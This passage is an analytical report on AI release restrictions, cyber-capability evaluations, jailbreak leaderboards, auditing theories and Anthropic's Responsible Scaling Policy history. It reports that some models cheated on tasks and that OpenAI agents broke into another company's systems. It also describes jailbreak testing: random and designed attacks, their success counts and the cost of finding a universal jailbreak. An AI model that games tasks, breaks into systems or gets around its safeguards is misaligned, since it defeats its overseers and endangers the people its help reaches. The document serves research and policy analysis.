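The restriction lasted nine weeks in its original form. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model of the same class with safeguards meant to stop ordinary users from hacking infrastructure or asking about sensitive biology. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, to a small group of defenders and infrastructure providers. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic had earlier considered all existing safeguards insufficient.

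Anthropic delayed general access to Mythos Preview's ordinary abilities by about two months and, if Fable 5's safeguards work, to its hacking abilities by longer. The restriction may have caused only part of this delay, since a company can also launch a large model gradually for commercial reasons, such as a shortage of computing power. Anthropic kept building in the meantime and had a modestly stronger successor ready by June. The restriction did not stop its own staff from using Mythos Preview to help make that successor.

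### The simulated network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Mythos Preview on a simulated attack on a company's network. The attack has 32 steps, and AISI estimates that it would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model was the first to complete the attack, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts, and that it averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

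OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then finished 2 of 10 attempts, in results that AISI published on 30 April and Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) described. That was 23 days after Anthropic's announcement, and anyone could already use GPT-5.5, as the blogger Willison (2026) noted. AISI's figures changed again in May:

| Model | Finished attempts | When reported |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | April 2026 |
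| GPT-5.5 | 2 of 10 | 30 April 2026 |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | May 2026 |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | May 2026 |

On the April figures, OpenAI had almost caught up with Anthropic within a month. The May figures, from AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, suggest that it had matched only an earlier version of Anthropic's model. The difference between 6 and 3 successes in 10 attempts each is weak evidence by itself, because two equally good models with nine successes between them would split at least that unevenly by chance about 37 percent of the time. But the newer Mythos Preview also finished 3 of 10 attempts at a second simulation that no other model had completed.

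The research organisation Epoch AI combined about 15 cybersecurity tests into a single index in *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). On this index, the version of Mythos Preview that Anthropic's partners received was about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90 percent interval 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). Some people had thought the two models were equal because they were looking at results for the earlier version of Mythos Preview, or at tests too easy to show a difference between them.

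Mythos Preview's advantage was clearest in exploiting known flaws. It is much less certain that it was better than earlier models at finding new ones. Serious flaws reported by 21 major organisations rose to 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May, but those organisations were also spending much more on the search. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked piece of software, the model found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI nevertheless concluded that the model's abilities were more than hype.

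AISI's simulations were easier than many real targets because they had no active defenders and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. The results show that a model can attack small, badly defended networks once it has access to them, but do not establish that it could break into a well-defended one.

### How far behind are open-weight models?

GPT-5.5 gave the public a capable model, but OpenAI still controlled the service and could cut off a customer who misused it. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because anyone can download the weights. Someone planning a serious attack may care more about when open-weight models match Mythos Preview than about when another company's service does.

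In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, both from Chinese companies, were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed models. For most of 2025 the gap had been 6 to 10 months.

GLM-5.2 came out in June. On short tasks it performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier. In the simulated network attack it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was nearly seven months older than GLM-5.2. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about five months behind on short tasks. In the network attack it did worse than a seven-month-old Claude model that was not among the best at hacking even when it was new, so the range of 4 to 7 months understates DeepSeek V4-Pro's lag on that test.

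If the same lag applied from April 2026, an open-weight equivalent of Mythos Preview would appear between August and November. But AISI compared the open models with older Claude models, not with Mythos Preview, and cautioned that the result does not predict whether open models will repeat Mythos Preview's more recent jump. AISI planned to test another open model, Kimi K3, once its developer had released the weights.

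Other estimates of the gap are somewhat longer, partly because they cover general ability. In May, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the frontier. In July, CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released in December 2025, about six months before GLM-5.2.

The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t* described an August evaluation that found the open model GLM-5.2 only a few months behind on capability but far behind on safety. AISI's testers had found it easy to get past the open models' refusals. The models are also cheap to run. AISI put the cost of a full attempt at a simulated network attack at about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5 or 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

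### Can restricting access slow building?

A rival that can use a model may be able to distil it, which means training its own model on the stronger model's outputs. This is usually easier than reaching the same ability independently. Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that the security company Graphistry had suggested GLM-5.2 might be an unauthorised distillation of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. Z.ai, which makes GLM-5.2, did not respond to Axios, and the claim remains unproven.

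If it is right, access to one model can help developers build another. Both models that Graphistry named were available to paying customers, but few outsiders could have collected Mythos Preview's outputs. Withholding a model might slow the developers that depend most on copying, but it would have little effect on a company such as OpenAI, which can train a frontier model from its own research. Project Glasswing's partners also included Google, itself a frontier developer, so the restriction did not keep the model from every rival.

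GPT-2's history suggests a limit to this effect too. OpenAI withheld the weights but published the method, which was all other groups needed to build similar models. OpenAI recognised the difficulty at the time, arguing that nobody could control this kind of research without slowing AI progress as a whole.

### What the announcements told rivals

Announcing a withheld model shows rivals that its abilities are achievable, even if they never see the model. A research manager asking for money then no longer has to argue that they might be. Anthropic also hinted at how to achieve them when it attributed Mythos Preview's hacking skill to the model's broader ability to understand and modify complex software. A rival could aim for the same result by making its models better at programming, which most were already trying to do.

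The announcement also gave competitors reason to think there was a market for the ability. Some of the world's largest technology companies and the bank JPMorganChase had joined the project, and Anthropic was charging participants $25 per million tokens (pieces of text) they sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

The Brown students wrote that they had set out to replicate the largest version of GPT-2 because OpenAI had not released it. According to Analytics India Magazine's *OpenAI’s Strategy Questioned As Grad Students Recreate The Infamous GPT-2*, they wanted to show that such work did not require a rich, elite laboratory. Solaiman and colleagues found online discussions about misusing GPT-2, which they attributed to the media coverage. The people involved showed little technical skill, and the discussions had declined by mid-May.

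But copying an existing model does not advance the frontier. Publicity would bring a more dangerous system closer only if it influenced developers such as NVIDIA, which built a model much larger than GPT-2, and there is no comparable testimony about NVIDIA's motives.

Other developers followed Anthropic's example less than they had followed OpenAI's. OpenAI made GPT-5.5 generally available, and its chief executive, Sam Altman, criticised restricted releases as "fear-based marketing", according to Developments Today's *New benchmark results narrow the distance between AI safety narratives*. OpenAI later limited the full hacking abilities of GPT-6 Astra to a small group of testers, but it did so after its own assessment of the model, so it isn't clear that Anthropic's example influenced the decision.

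### Why matching dates cannot show the cause

Anthropic's announcement can hardly have led OpenAI to build GPT-5.5, which appeared soon afterwards. Training and testing a frontier model takes months, so OpenAI must have done most of the work before 7 April. At most, the announcement could have affected when OpenAI released the model and with what safeguards.

Outsiders can't tell even that from the dates. OpenAI may have always planned to release GPT-5.5 when it did, may have held it back for two weeks to add protections, or may have brought it forward from June because Anthropic was getting the attention.

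General progress is enough to explain why GPT-5.5 matched Claude Mythos Preview. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI sees hacking ability as increasingly a by-product of improvements in programming and in working independently. Two companies pursuing those improvements would reach similar abilities at similar times whether or not either announced anything. If AISI is right, a developer could not easily agree to avoid only this danger, because it would have to hold back the skills that make its models useful to programmers.

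Epoch AI's trend roughly indicates when OpenAI might have matched the stronger version of Mythos Preview without any influence from Anthropic. That version was seven months ahead of the trend and GPT-5.5 was three months ahead, a gap of about four months at the usual pace. But the uncertainty interval for Mythos Preview alone is ten months wide, so a rival could slow down or speed up by several months in response to a warning and its results would still fall within that interval.

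The dates also record when the public learned about a model, which the company may already have had for months. OpenAI's release plans from before 7 April would be better evidence, just as Leahy's announced release date is for his copy of GPT-2.

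## Independent testers that name other companies' models

OpenAI and Anthropic each decided what to tell the public about their own models. An outside tester can report a danger that a developer hasn't mentioned, and can compare rival models by the same measure. But it can't withhold another company's model or improve that model's safeguards, so its findings delay a model only if the developer, or somebody with power over the developer, acts on them.

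### Four models under the same attacks

On 29 July 2026 FAR.AI, a research nonprofit in Berkeley, California, ranked four companies' leading models by how well they resisted jailbreaks. A jailbreak gets a model to answer a request that its safeguards should make it refuse. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, the successor to Elon Musk's xAI.

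The team collected techniques, most of them already public, and combined them into 1,500 attacks. A program assembled 1,000 at random, and an experienced tester designed the other 500. The harmful requests covered biology, chemistry, radiological and nuclear material, explosives, and hacking. An attack counted as a "universal" jailbreak if it worked on at least 75 percent of the requests in one of these areas. The team then estimated what an attacker with the same tools would spend, on average, to find a universal jailbreak by random search.

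| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 designed attacks | Estimated cost of finding one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | More than $14,000 |

FAR.AI's announcement, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a gap of more than a hundredfold. That is true of Grok 4.5, but the figure for Gemini 3.1 Pro is at least fiftyfold. The upper limit is unknown for both models because the search never succeeded against the two strongest models.

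Those two models may still have weaknesses. If one random attack in 400 worked on a model, a tester who tried 1,000 would miss them all about 8 percent of the time. The team also left out attacks that adapt after each refusal, which are often more powerful. FAR.AI's chief executive, Adam Gleave, was explicit that this was not the hardest possible test, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*

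The program that graded the answers also made mistakes. In a sample of 600 answers checked by hand, it missed about 24 percent of the successful attacks and counted 2.3 percent of the failed ones as successful, so the totals are more likely too low than too high. The graders looked for specific, relevant instructions but did not check whether the instructions were accurate or would have helped a real attacker.

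FAR.AI was therefore testing safeguards, not dangerous capabilities. A developer whose model fails can add safeguards and has no particular reason to stop building, so the finding will probably delay a release if it delays anything.

An attacker also needs to jailbreak only one model. Among these four, the cheapest universal jailbreak cost $58. If SpaceXAI had matched the best safeguards, the cheapest would still have cost $278, and the price would have risen above $14,000 only if Google had matched them too. This assumes the four models are equally useful to an attacker, which they may not be, but the weakest safeguards determine the attacker's cost just as company D determined the length of the delay in the earlier example. Open-weight models make the problem worse. In May, FAR.AI had reported that attackers with little skill got past the safeguards of DeepSeek V4-Pro at least 98 percent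 of the time in every area it tested.

### A minimum standard taken from competitors

Alongside the ranking, FAR.AI published its Minimal Standard for Safeguards. A model meets it if no known or easily discovered version of the tested jailbreaks can reliably get usable help with mass-casualty weapons or cyberattacks. Timm and colleagues stress that a model can meet the standard and still be insecure. A model that fails it is open to attacks that competitors already know how to stop.

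They recommend several layers of defence, so that a jailbreak has to get past all of them at once. Separate filters can screen what users ask and what the model answers, while monitors watch the model's reasoning and internal activity for signs that it is about to give harmful help. Developers can also train the model to put their instructions above a user's.

Barnes wanted developers to agree on a standard before any of them had a dangerous model. FAR.AI's standard began without signatures, penalties or a duty to pause. A company can hardly call its requirement impossible when two competitors have already met it. But a standard built from what companies already do can't require a defence that none of them has, however serious the danger.

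Meeting the standard may take a while. Timm and colleagues attribute the strongest safeguards to more than a year of work on the layered defences that Anthropic and OpenAI introduced in mid-2025. A company starting now would probably need less time because it could copy published methods. If a law made the standard a condition of release, a company with weak safeguards might have to hold back a finished model for months. While the standard is voluntary, the company can release the model first and improve its safeguards later.

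### What the named companies did next

FAR.AI gave every company the full findings in confidence before publication, according to its press release, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026). Rohin Shah, who directs safety and alignment research at Google DeepMind, responded that the results did not comprehensively assess Gemini's security, because some jailbreaks are more serious than others. SpaceXAI did not answer a request for comment. It also had not responded two weeks earlier, when Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reported another outside group's findings about Grok.

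SpaceXAI released Grok 4.6 about two weeks after the ranking, so any delay was probably short. Its model card, the developer's published description of the model, covers jailbreaks and safeguards. But xAI had already listed both subjects in the Grok 4.5 card, where it described the safeguards as "high-precision and non-intrusive". Including them again isn't evidence that the company was responding to FAR.AI.

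The evidence of a later improvement is better. The security company F5 scores models on an index of how well they resist attack. F5 Labs' *Capability Is Closing the Open-Closed Gap* shows that in August, Grok 4.3's successor had the lowest score on the leaderboard, 45.20, compared with 70.28 for Grok 4.3. Grok 4.7 later reached 93.31 and third place in F5 Labs' *CASI and ARS Leaderboards*. SpaceXAI seems to have strengthened its safeguards considerably within a few months.

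FAR.AI's ranking may have contributed to SpaceXAI's decision to do the extra work, but the company was also facing F5's low score, the Axios report and a lawsuit over Grok's images, and it may have planned the work already. Even if the ranking prompted the work, SpaceXAI may have done it alongside the rest of Grok 4.7's development without delaying the model.

A similar sequence had occurred a year earlier. *Elon Musk released xAI's Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) described criticism of the company for not publishing a safety report, which other leading developers usually do. About five weeks later, when Grok 4 was already on sale, xAI published its *Grok 4 Model Card* (2025), which described safeguards against helping with weapons. The criticism may have prompted the card or only hurried it. Legal duties in the European Union (EU) may also have played a part, since the card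 mentions customers there.

In *Scaling Our Impact, Accelerating Critical Research*, FAR.AI claims more directly that its work led OpenAI and Google to make fixes in GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. It credits its tests of GPT-5 and its disclosure of a test of whether models try to persuade people of harmful ideas. A tester has an interest in reporting such successes, but it is also well placed to know whether a company fixed a flaw after hearing about it.

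Google's improvement did not last. In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, FAR.AI found that Gemini 3 Pro almost never refused requests to persuade people of harmful ideas, while newer models from OpenAI and Anthropic had continued to improve. A company that fixes one model may lose the fix when it trains the next, so testers have to repeat their work with every major release.

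Other testers now name companies' models too. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* had 78 model reports by late 2026. In its test of safeguards against chemical weapons, a single attempt to get past them had a 5.7 percent chance of success on Google's Gemini 4 Neon and a 1.4 percent chance on OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Gray Swan and FAR.AI used different tests, so these figures can't show whether Google improved after FAR.AI's report.

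Rankings also depend on which weakness a tester measures, so a company can advertise whichever ranking it wins. According to iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models*, two Gemini 4 models resisted hidden malicious instructions better than any others that Gray Swan tested. But on another test, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated on 62.8 percent of tasks, and Grok 4.7, which did very well on F5's index, cheated on 50.9 percent.

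### When a government does the testing

Governments can restrict access to a model as well as publish test results. *New Model Releases From OpenAI, SpaceXAI, and Meta* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI first limited GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" because the US government wanted time to assess it. OpenAI then launched the model publicly on 9 July. The government had earlier told Anthropic to restrict access to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 because it feared their hacking abilities, and Anthropic took both models offline for several weeks.

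These interventions delayed or interrupted public access, but there is no sign that they delayed the building of either company's next model. In OpenAI's case, the delay allowed time for a test and was not a response to a test's findings.

It can also be hard to agree on what counts as a failure, as the case against Fable 5 shows. Willison quotes an Atlantic article in which the security expert Katie Moussouris described giving the model deliberately insecure code. The model refused to review the code for security problems but complied when asked to fix it. Moussouris regarded this as the model working as intended for defenders. A few weeks later, FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. A government worried about capability and a tester measuring safeguards may therefore reach very different conclusions about the same model.

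Foreign developers are harder to influence. The assessments of DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2 by the US agency CAISI and Britain's AISI may persuade American or British organisations not to use those Chinese models. They can't make a Chinese company change its plans, and they can't recall weights that people have already downloaded.

There is some evidence that naming a weakness has not been enough to get DeepSeek to fix it. FAR.AI found that a public jailbreak written for the previous model worked unchanged on V4-Pro. DeepSeek may have seen little point in fixing the weakness, since anyone with the weights can try to train the safeguards away.

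Publishing how far a foreign rival has progressed might speed up the race. CAISI estimated that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind. DeepSeek can use that figure as a target, and American companies can cite it as a reason not to slow down. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader takes more risk when the second-place team is close. A report that covered only safeguards would have less of this effect, because it would not show who was ahead.

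A government agency is also less credible when it criticises foreign competitors of its own country's companies. Even if the tests are sound, the foreign developer can dismiss the result as trade policy. Tests run jointly with the developer's own government would be harder to dismiss, though both governments would learn more about each other's models. DeepSeek's internal plans aren't public, so outsiders can't tell whether CAISI's findings slowed the company, sped it up or made no difference.

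### How Apollo Research expects auditing to help

Apollo Research, which tests models for dangerous abilities and deceptive behaviour, set out its reasoning in Apollo Research's *Theories of Change for AI Auditing* (2023). It traces an AI system's effects back through the system's abilities and training to the decisions of the organisation that built it. Auditors can look for problems at each stage, and a bad result has different consequences depending on where they look:

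| Type of audit | What auditors examine | What a bad result could hold up |
|---|---|---|
| AI system evaluation | What the system can do and tends to do | Its release |
| Training design | Data, computing power and plans for training | The start of training |
| Deployment | Who will use the system, and with what tools | Its release to those users |
| Security | Protection against theft, leaks and misuse | Copying by others |
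| Governance | How developers and regulators make decisions | Any of these, indirectly |

Auditing training plans is the clearest way to delay the building of a dangerous system, because most other audits begin once there is something to examine. FAR.AI's leaderboard evaluates finished, public models, so it came too late to affect whether those four models were built.

Apollo Research expects audits to give safety researchers more time by delaying deployment and perhaps training. A company that expects an audit may also be more careful from the start. If an audit before release catches a model acting against its developers' intentions, researchers can correct their methods and try again. Without a test, their first failure might be a catastrophe. Convincing demonstrations could also lead governments to require safety measures or slow AI development.

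Outside auditors have an advantage over a company's own staff because they have less to gain from a launch and don't have to worry about slowing down their colleagues.

The plan relies on large assumptions, and the first two are that regulations require independent outside audits and require action after a worrying result. Apollo Research acknowledges that auditors' recommendations need a regulator's authority behind them. It also warns that audits can create false confidence, that developers can fit their models to the tests, and that tests of behaviour can't guarantee safety.

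One benefit it lists would work against delaying other developers, since good audits make AI a less risky investment and so may attract more money to it. Apollo Research wants people to enjoy the benefits of safe AI, so it counts this in auditing's favour.

### From a published finding to a developer's decision

Where no regulator is required to act, other people must put pressure on the developer. Customers could refuse to buy a model with weak safeguards. FAR.AI suggests that governments require its standard when they buy AI services, which would mean a large group of customers making the same demand. But customers also dislike models that refuse harmless requests. SpaceXAI advertised Grok 4.5's safeguards as "non-intrusive", presumably because it thought this would appeal to customers.

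A poor result on FAR.AI's test might make investors worry about lawsuits and damage to a company's reputation. But it gives them only a modest reason to withdraw, because FAR.AI says that existing methods can fix every weakness it found, and an investor could sensibly pay for the fixes. Investors would have much more cause for alarm if a test found that nobody knew how to make a model safe.

Testers may get the quickest results by going to the company's own staff. A safety team that receives a confidential report can show its managers specific failures and ask for time to repair them. If FAR.AI's account of the 2025 fixes is right, this has already worked at OpenAI and Google. Publication may have added little in those cases, or managers may have paid attention because the findings might be published.

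Testers can also supply evidence directly to regulators. The European Commission has chosen FAR.AI to lead a group that will help its AI Office assess models' chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. The group's findings would go to an authority with legal powers, so they would have a better chance of changing a release than a public ranking does.

Rankings could also lead rivals to compete on safety. Gray Swan co-founder Zico Kolter hopes the company's tracker will start such a "race to the top", iAfrica reports. Anthropic, which did well in FAR.AI's tests, said the findings reflected its sustained investment in safeguards, so at least one high scorer saw some value in the result. If customers care about safety, the companies at the bottom have a reason to catch up, and Grok's rise on F5's index is consistent with this.

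Competition to build better safeguards doesn't necessarily slow the development of more capable models. It may even speed it up, because a company with strong safeguards can release a powerful model with less fear of misuse. The competition would delay development only if rivals treated weak safeguards as a reason to stop training, and FAR.AI's standard doesn't require that.

Malicious users can also read a ranking. FAR.AI withheld the details of successful attacks but disclosed which models they had worked on. Some attackers might otherwise have taken much longer to find this out. The warning therefore does more harm the longer a named company takes to respond.

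### The dispute over evaluators' power and independence

*How the flagship project of the AI Safety Community ended up helping AI Corporations*, by an adviser to the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluation has done more harm than good. The author wants governments to ban superintelligence and sees Apollo Research, METR and the UK AI Security Institute as a distraction from that goal.

The essay argues that Apollo Research's first two assumptions are false because no regulations require outside audits or action after them. Its author knew of no outside evaluation that had blocked, delayed or restricted a model. The US government's requests in 2026 have since shown that a government can delay or interrupt a model's use, but those requests did not come from a routine system in which a failed test leads to a halt.

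Several readers replied that regulations do exist, including the EU's AI Act and laws in California and New York, and that evaluators had helped get some of them passed. One pointed out that the EU's code of practice requires outside evaluation for the most serious risks. This is a good answer to the claim about Apollo Research's first assumption but a weaker answer to the claim about the second, since a law can require a test without requiring the developer to stop if the model fails.

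Other readers argued that the essay had the order wrong, because legislators find it difficult to require tests that nobody has invented. Evaluators have to develop the methods first, and once working organisations exist, a law only has to make their services compulsory. One commenter compared this with American drug regulation, where the strict approval rules of 1962 followed a public disaster and built on earlier, weaker rules. The author would reply that evaluators have taken money and attention from the campaign for such laws. Nobody in the exchange could show what that money would otherwise have achieved.

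The author's second complaint is that evaluators misplace the burden of proof. They let companies continue until someone else shows that a model is dangerous, when the companies should have to show that their work won't kill everyone. This matters most in Karnofsky's grey zone, where nobody can prove either claim, so the company would continue under the evaluators' approach but stop under the author's. A commenter sympathetic to caution replied that in countries such as the United States, an activity is legal until someone persuades legislators to restrict it, so the public has to make the case for regulation whether or not evaluators exist.

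Another reader worried that officials who know little about AI may be less concerned than they should be after hearing an honest test result that a model can't yet cause a particular catastrophe.

The essay's third complaint is that evaluators depend on the companies they test. A developer can decide whether and when a tester gets early access, and under what confidentiality terms. Insiders told the author that they couldn't criticise companies publicly without losing access. Barnes had said in an interview that METR's early work was not meaningful oversight, partly because confidentiality agreements gave it no formal permission to raise an alarm.

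The author also lists people who have moved between evaluators and AI companies, and personal ties between their leaders. Some readers called this guilt by association and wanted evidence that these connections had distorted decisions. They added that financial regulators also recruit from the industry they oversee because expertise is scarce. The author answered that companies hide information, so outsiders have to consider incentives and relationships before they have proof of wrongdoing.

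FAR.AI has some of the same ties. Gleave used to work at Google DeepMind and sits on METR's board, and some of FAR.AI's funding came from a fund supported by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body. Yet FAR.AI publicly ranked Google DeepMind's model near the bottom. METR published an unflattering report in August 2026 on how OpenAI's agents had broken into another company's systems. Close ties do not always stop a tester from publishing criticism, though they may still influence which tests it chooses or what it leaves out.

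FAR.AI also depended less on the companies' goodwill because it tested models that were already available to customers. A tester that waits for release can publish what it likes, but the model it names is already in use. To delay a release, let alone a training run, a tester needs access earlier, which requires the developer's permission unless a law gives it that right.

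## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

A developer, unlike an outside tester, can hold back a model that is found to be dangerous, and it can promise in advance to do so. Anthropic was the first company to publish a detailed policy of this kind, in September 2023. It has revised the policy several times since, most drastically in February 2026, when it dropped the promise to pause.

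### Safety levels and a promise to pause

The original policy set out a series of AI Safety Levels (ASLs). Each level paired a set of dangerous capabilities with the safeguards Anthropic would need before it trained or released a model with those capabilities. Anthropic (2026) explains that it defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, because it could not yet specify safeguards for models several generations away. If a model was about to reach a level before that level's safeguards were ready, Anthropic would pause.

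ASL-3 mainly addressed the risk that people with limited resources might use a model to make chemical or biological weapons. Its deployment standard was meant to stop users from getting help making such weapons, and its security standard was meant to stop thieves from taking the model's weights.

Anthropic also promised to test its models every three months, with a sixfold margin so that the tests would give warning before further scaling took a model past a threshold. In October 2024, it reviewed its compliance and found that one round of tests had finished three days late, some tests had left out basic techniques for getting the best performance from a model, and the tests in one area had failed to show the sixfold margin (Anthropic, 2026). Anthropic judged that these shortfalls had not made its models appreciably less safe, but concluded that it needed to track its compliance better and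 that the policy needed more flexibility. Version 2.0, published the same month, extended the testing interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a more general requirement.

Version 2.0 also changed what would happen if a model could replicate itself, the ability that Barnes's group had chosen to test first. This would have triggered stricter safeguards under the original policy, but now it would lead only to more tests and faster preparation. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the company had set the original threshold partly to have one in place while it worked out what the threats were. It had since decided that self-replication at the level it first had in mind did not call for ASL-3.

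These changes may all have been sensible. But a rival that took Anthropic's 2023 threshold as a sign of where the danger began would have learned a year later that Anthropic had changed its mind.

### METR's outline and its escape clause

METR published its own account of the idea a week after Anthropic's policy. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) credits the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano with much of the content, and Karnofsky and Chris Painter with help on how to present it. METR wanted a developer to state:

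- which capabilities would make it unsafe to continue
- which protections it needs to contain the risk
- how it will test for early warning signs
- whether it is prepared to pause if the protections aren't ready
- how outsiders can check that it keeps its word

METR expected some pauses to be long. If a model might cause human extinction or automate AI research, adequate protection might require advances in basic science, and METR suggested that a policy could commit the developer to pause indefinitely in the meantime.

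METR also saw that careful developers might slow down while careless ones rushed ahead, so it suggested an escape clause. A developer could continue only if it believed that other developers posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other way to prevent that risk, including intensive lobbying for regulation. It would then have to warn its employees, its board and the authorities that its own work was no longer safe, and keep pressing for limits on all developers, including itself.

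Anthropic's policy had a clause for loosening its own restrictions, which GovAI traces to a footnote. Under the first version, Anthropic might do so in an "extreme emergency", for example if a clearly bad actor was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version set a much lower bar. Anthropic could lower its safeguards if another developer had passed one of the policy's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent protections. Anthropic would then put significant effort into persuading the US government to act.

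In 2026, Karnofsky thought METR's wording had relied too much on tests to show how dangerous models were, and on politicians' willingness to assume AI was dangerous until proven safe. If he rewrote the clause, he would tone down the language about immediate and unacceptable risk. That would make the clause easier to use honestly in the grey zone, but using it would also cause less alarm.

### Karnofsky's goals and Anthropic's promises

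In his essay on version 3.0, Karnofsky described three goals that he had for these policies in 2023:

1. Make developers work urgently on safeguards.
2. Try out practices that governments could later require.
3. Build common knowledge about which AI systems are dangerous and what would make them safer.

None of these requires an unbreakable promise. He wrote that many people who criticised the idea as unrealistic had wrongly assumed that a large voluntary pause was a core goal. He thought it just about possible that a few developers, if far ahead of everyone else, might slow AI development somewhat because of their policies.

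Anthropic gave outsiders a different impression. In *Responsible Capability Scaling*, a statement welcoming the British government's support for such policies, the company said it was adopting its policy "unilaterally" and called its "commitment to pause the scaling" perhaps the policy's most notable feature. As late as May 2025, *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described the policy as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate safeguards.

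Oliver Habryka, a longstanding critic of Anthropic in the AI safety community, says its employees told him much the same in private. When he asked them about what he understood to be an earlier promise not to advance AI capabilities, many denied that Anthropic had broken such a promise. They said the RSP, by contrast, was an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to. He says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy tied Anthropic to the mast, like Ulysses sailing past the Sirens.

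Habryka made an exception for Karnofsky, whose remarks to him had been clear and consistent. Another reader was less sure, because Karnofsky's 2024 primer defined an if-then commitment as a promise to delay AI development if necessary, without mentioning an escape clause in the definition. Karnofsky replied that his writing had generally discussed escape clauses and had always presented government policy as the way these commitments would reduce risk.

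Karnofsky accepted that the complaints about broken promises probably had some truth in them, but he was surprised that so few people could say who had promised what, or which decisions they had based on those promises. He also wished that the original policy had not looked so much like a set of unilateral commitments. Habryka's account relies on his memory of private conversations, but Anthropic's published statements support it. GovAI, which is fairly sympathetic to the company, agrees that Anthropic gave the impression it had made a binding promise and failed to correct that impression.

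Critics had disliked the policy's name from the start. *On Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* quotes Habryka's objection to the name and offers "Conditional Pause Commitments" as one alternative. Another critic pointed out in 2023 that a "responsible fishing policy" implies the fishing will continue.

### What the policy changed inside the company

Karnofsky's best evidence that the policy worked is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks. He believes that without something very like the RSP, the company's models would have been easier to misuse for chemical and biological weapons. Anthropic's researchers developed filters called Constitutional Classifiers largely because the policy created pressure to resist jailbreaks.

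Many other people then had to cooperate. Engineers had to add the filters to the systems that serve customers without making those systems slow or expensive. Staff had to handle complaints about harmless requests being blocked and decide which customers to exempt. Companies that offered Claude on their own platforms had to run the same filters. Most of these people had other priorities, and some had their own ideas about what was dangerous. The policy gave them a shared goal, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer had to make sure they met it.

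FAR.AI did not find a universal jailbreak for Claude Fable 5, which is consistent with this account. But it didn't find one for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol either, so Anthropic's policy was not the only way to achieve this result. Karnofsky was unsure whether these defences justified all the effort that went into them.

He thought the results for security were mixed. Anthropic hired more security staff and worked hard to limit how fast data could leave its systems, so that stealing a model's weights would take longer. But people at the company disagreed about what the ASL-3 security standard required. On one reading it was achievable but not very ambitious, and on another it was ambitious but not reasonably achievable.

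In May 2025, the month it activated ASL-3, Anthropic narrowed the security standard in version 2.2 of the policy so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic argued that the main danger was large numbers of people getting unrestricted access to a model, which was more likely to happen through a universal jailbreak than through theft. This argument is reasonable, but the timing shows that a company can adjust its own promise just before it takes effect.

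Publishing an account of the safeguards also had some influence. Karnofsky reported that when colleagues proposed weakening a protection, someone would often point out that Anthropic would have to explain the change in its next update.

The policy does not appear to have delayed any model for long. It improved the safeguards on Claude Opus 4, but Anthropic had those ASL-3 safeguards ready in time for the model's release and said it had put them in place at reasonable cost.

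Anthropic would have had to do much more if a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, which gave it a reason not to declare that one had. One of these thresholds, AI R&D-4, applied to a model that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher at Anthropic. On 10 February 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed it. The company admitted that it was increasingly hard to rule out that a model had crossed the threshold, and that the decision depended on more subjective judgments than it would have liked. Two weeks later, Anthropic removed the threshold in version 3.0 of the policy.

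Anthropic may well have judged the model correctly. It also published a report on the risk that the model might sabotage its work, which covered some of what the policy would have required if the model had crossed the threshold. But outsiders had no good way to tell whether Anthropic had decided a close case honestly or had chosen the answer that suited it.

### What version 3.0 dropped and what replaced it

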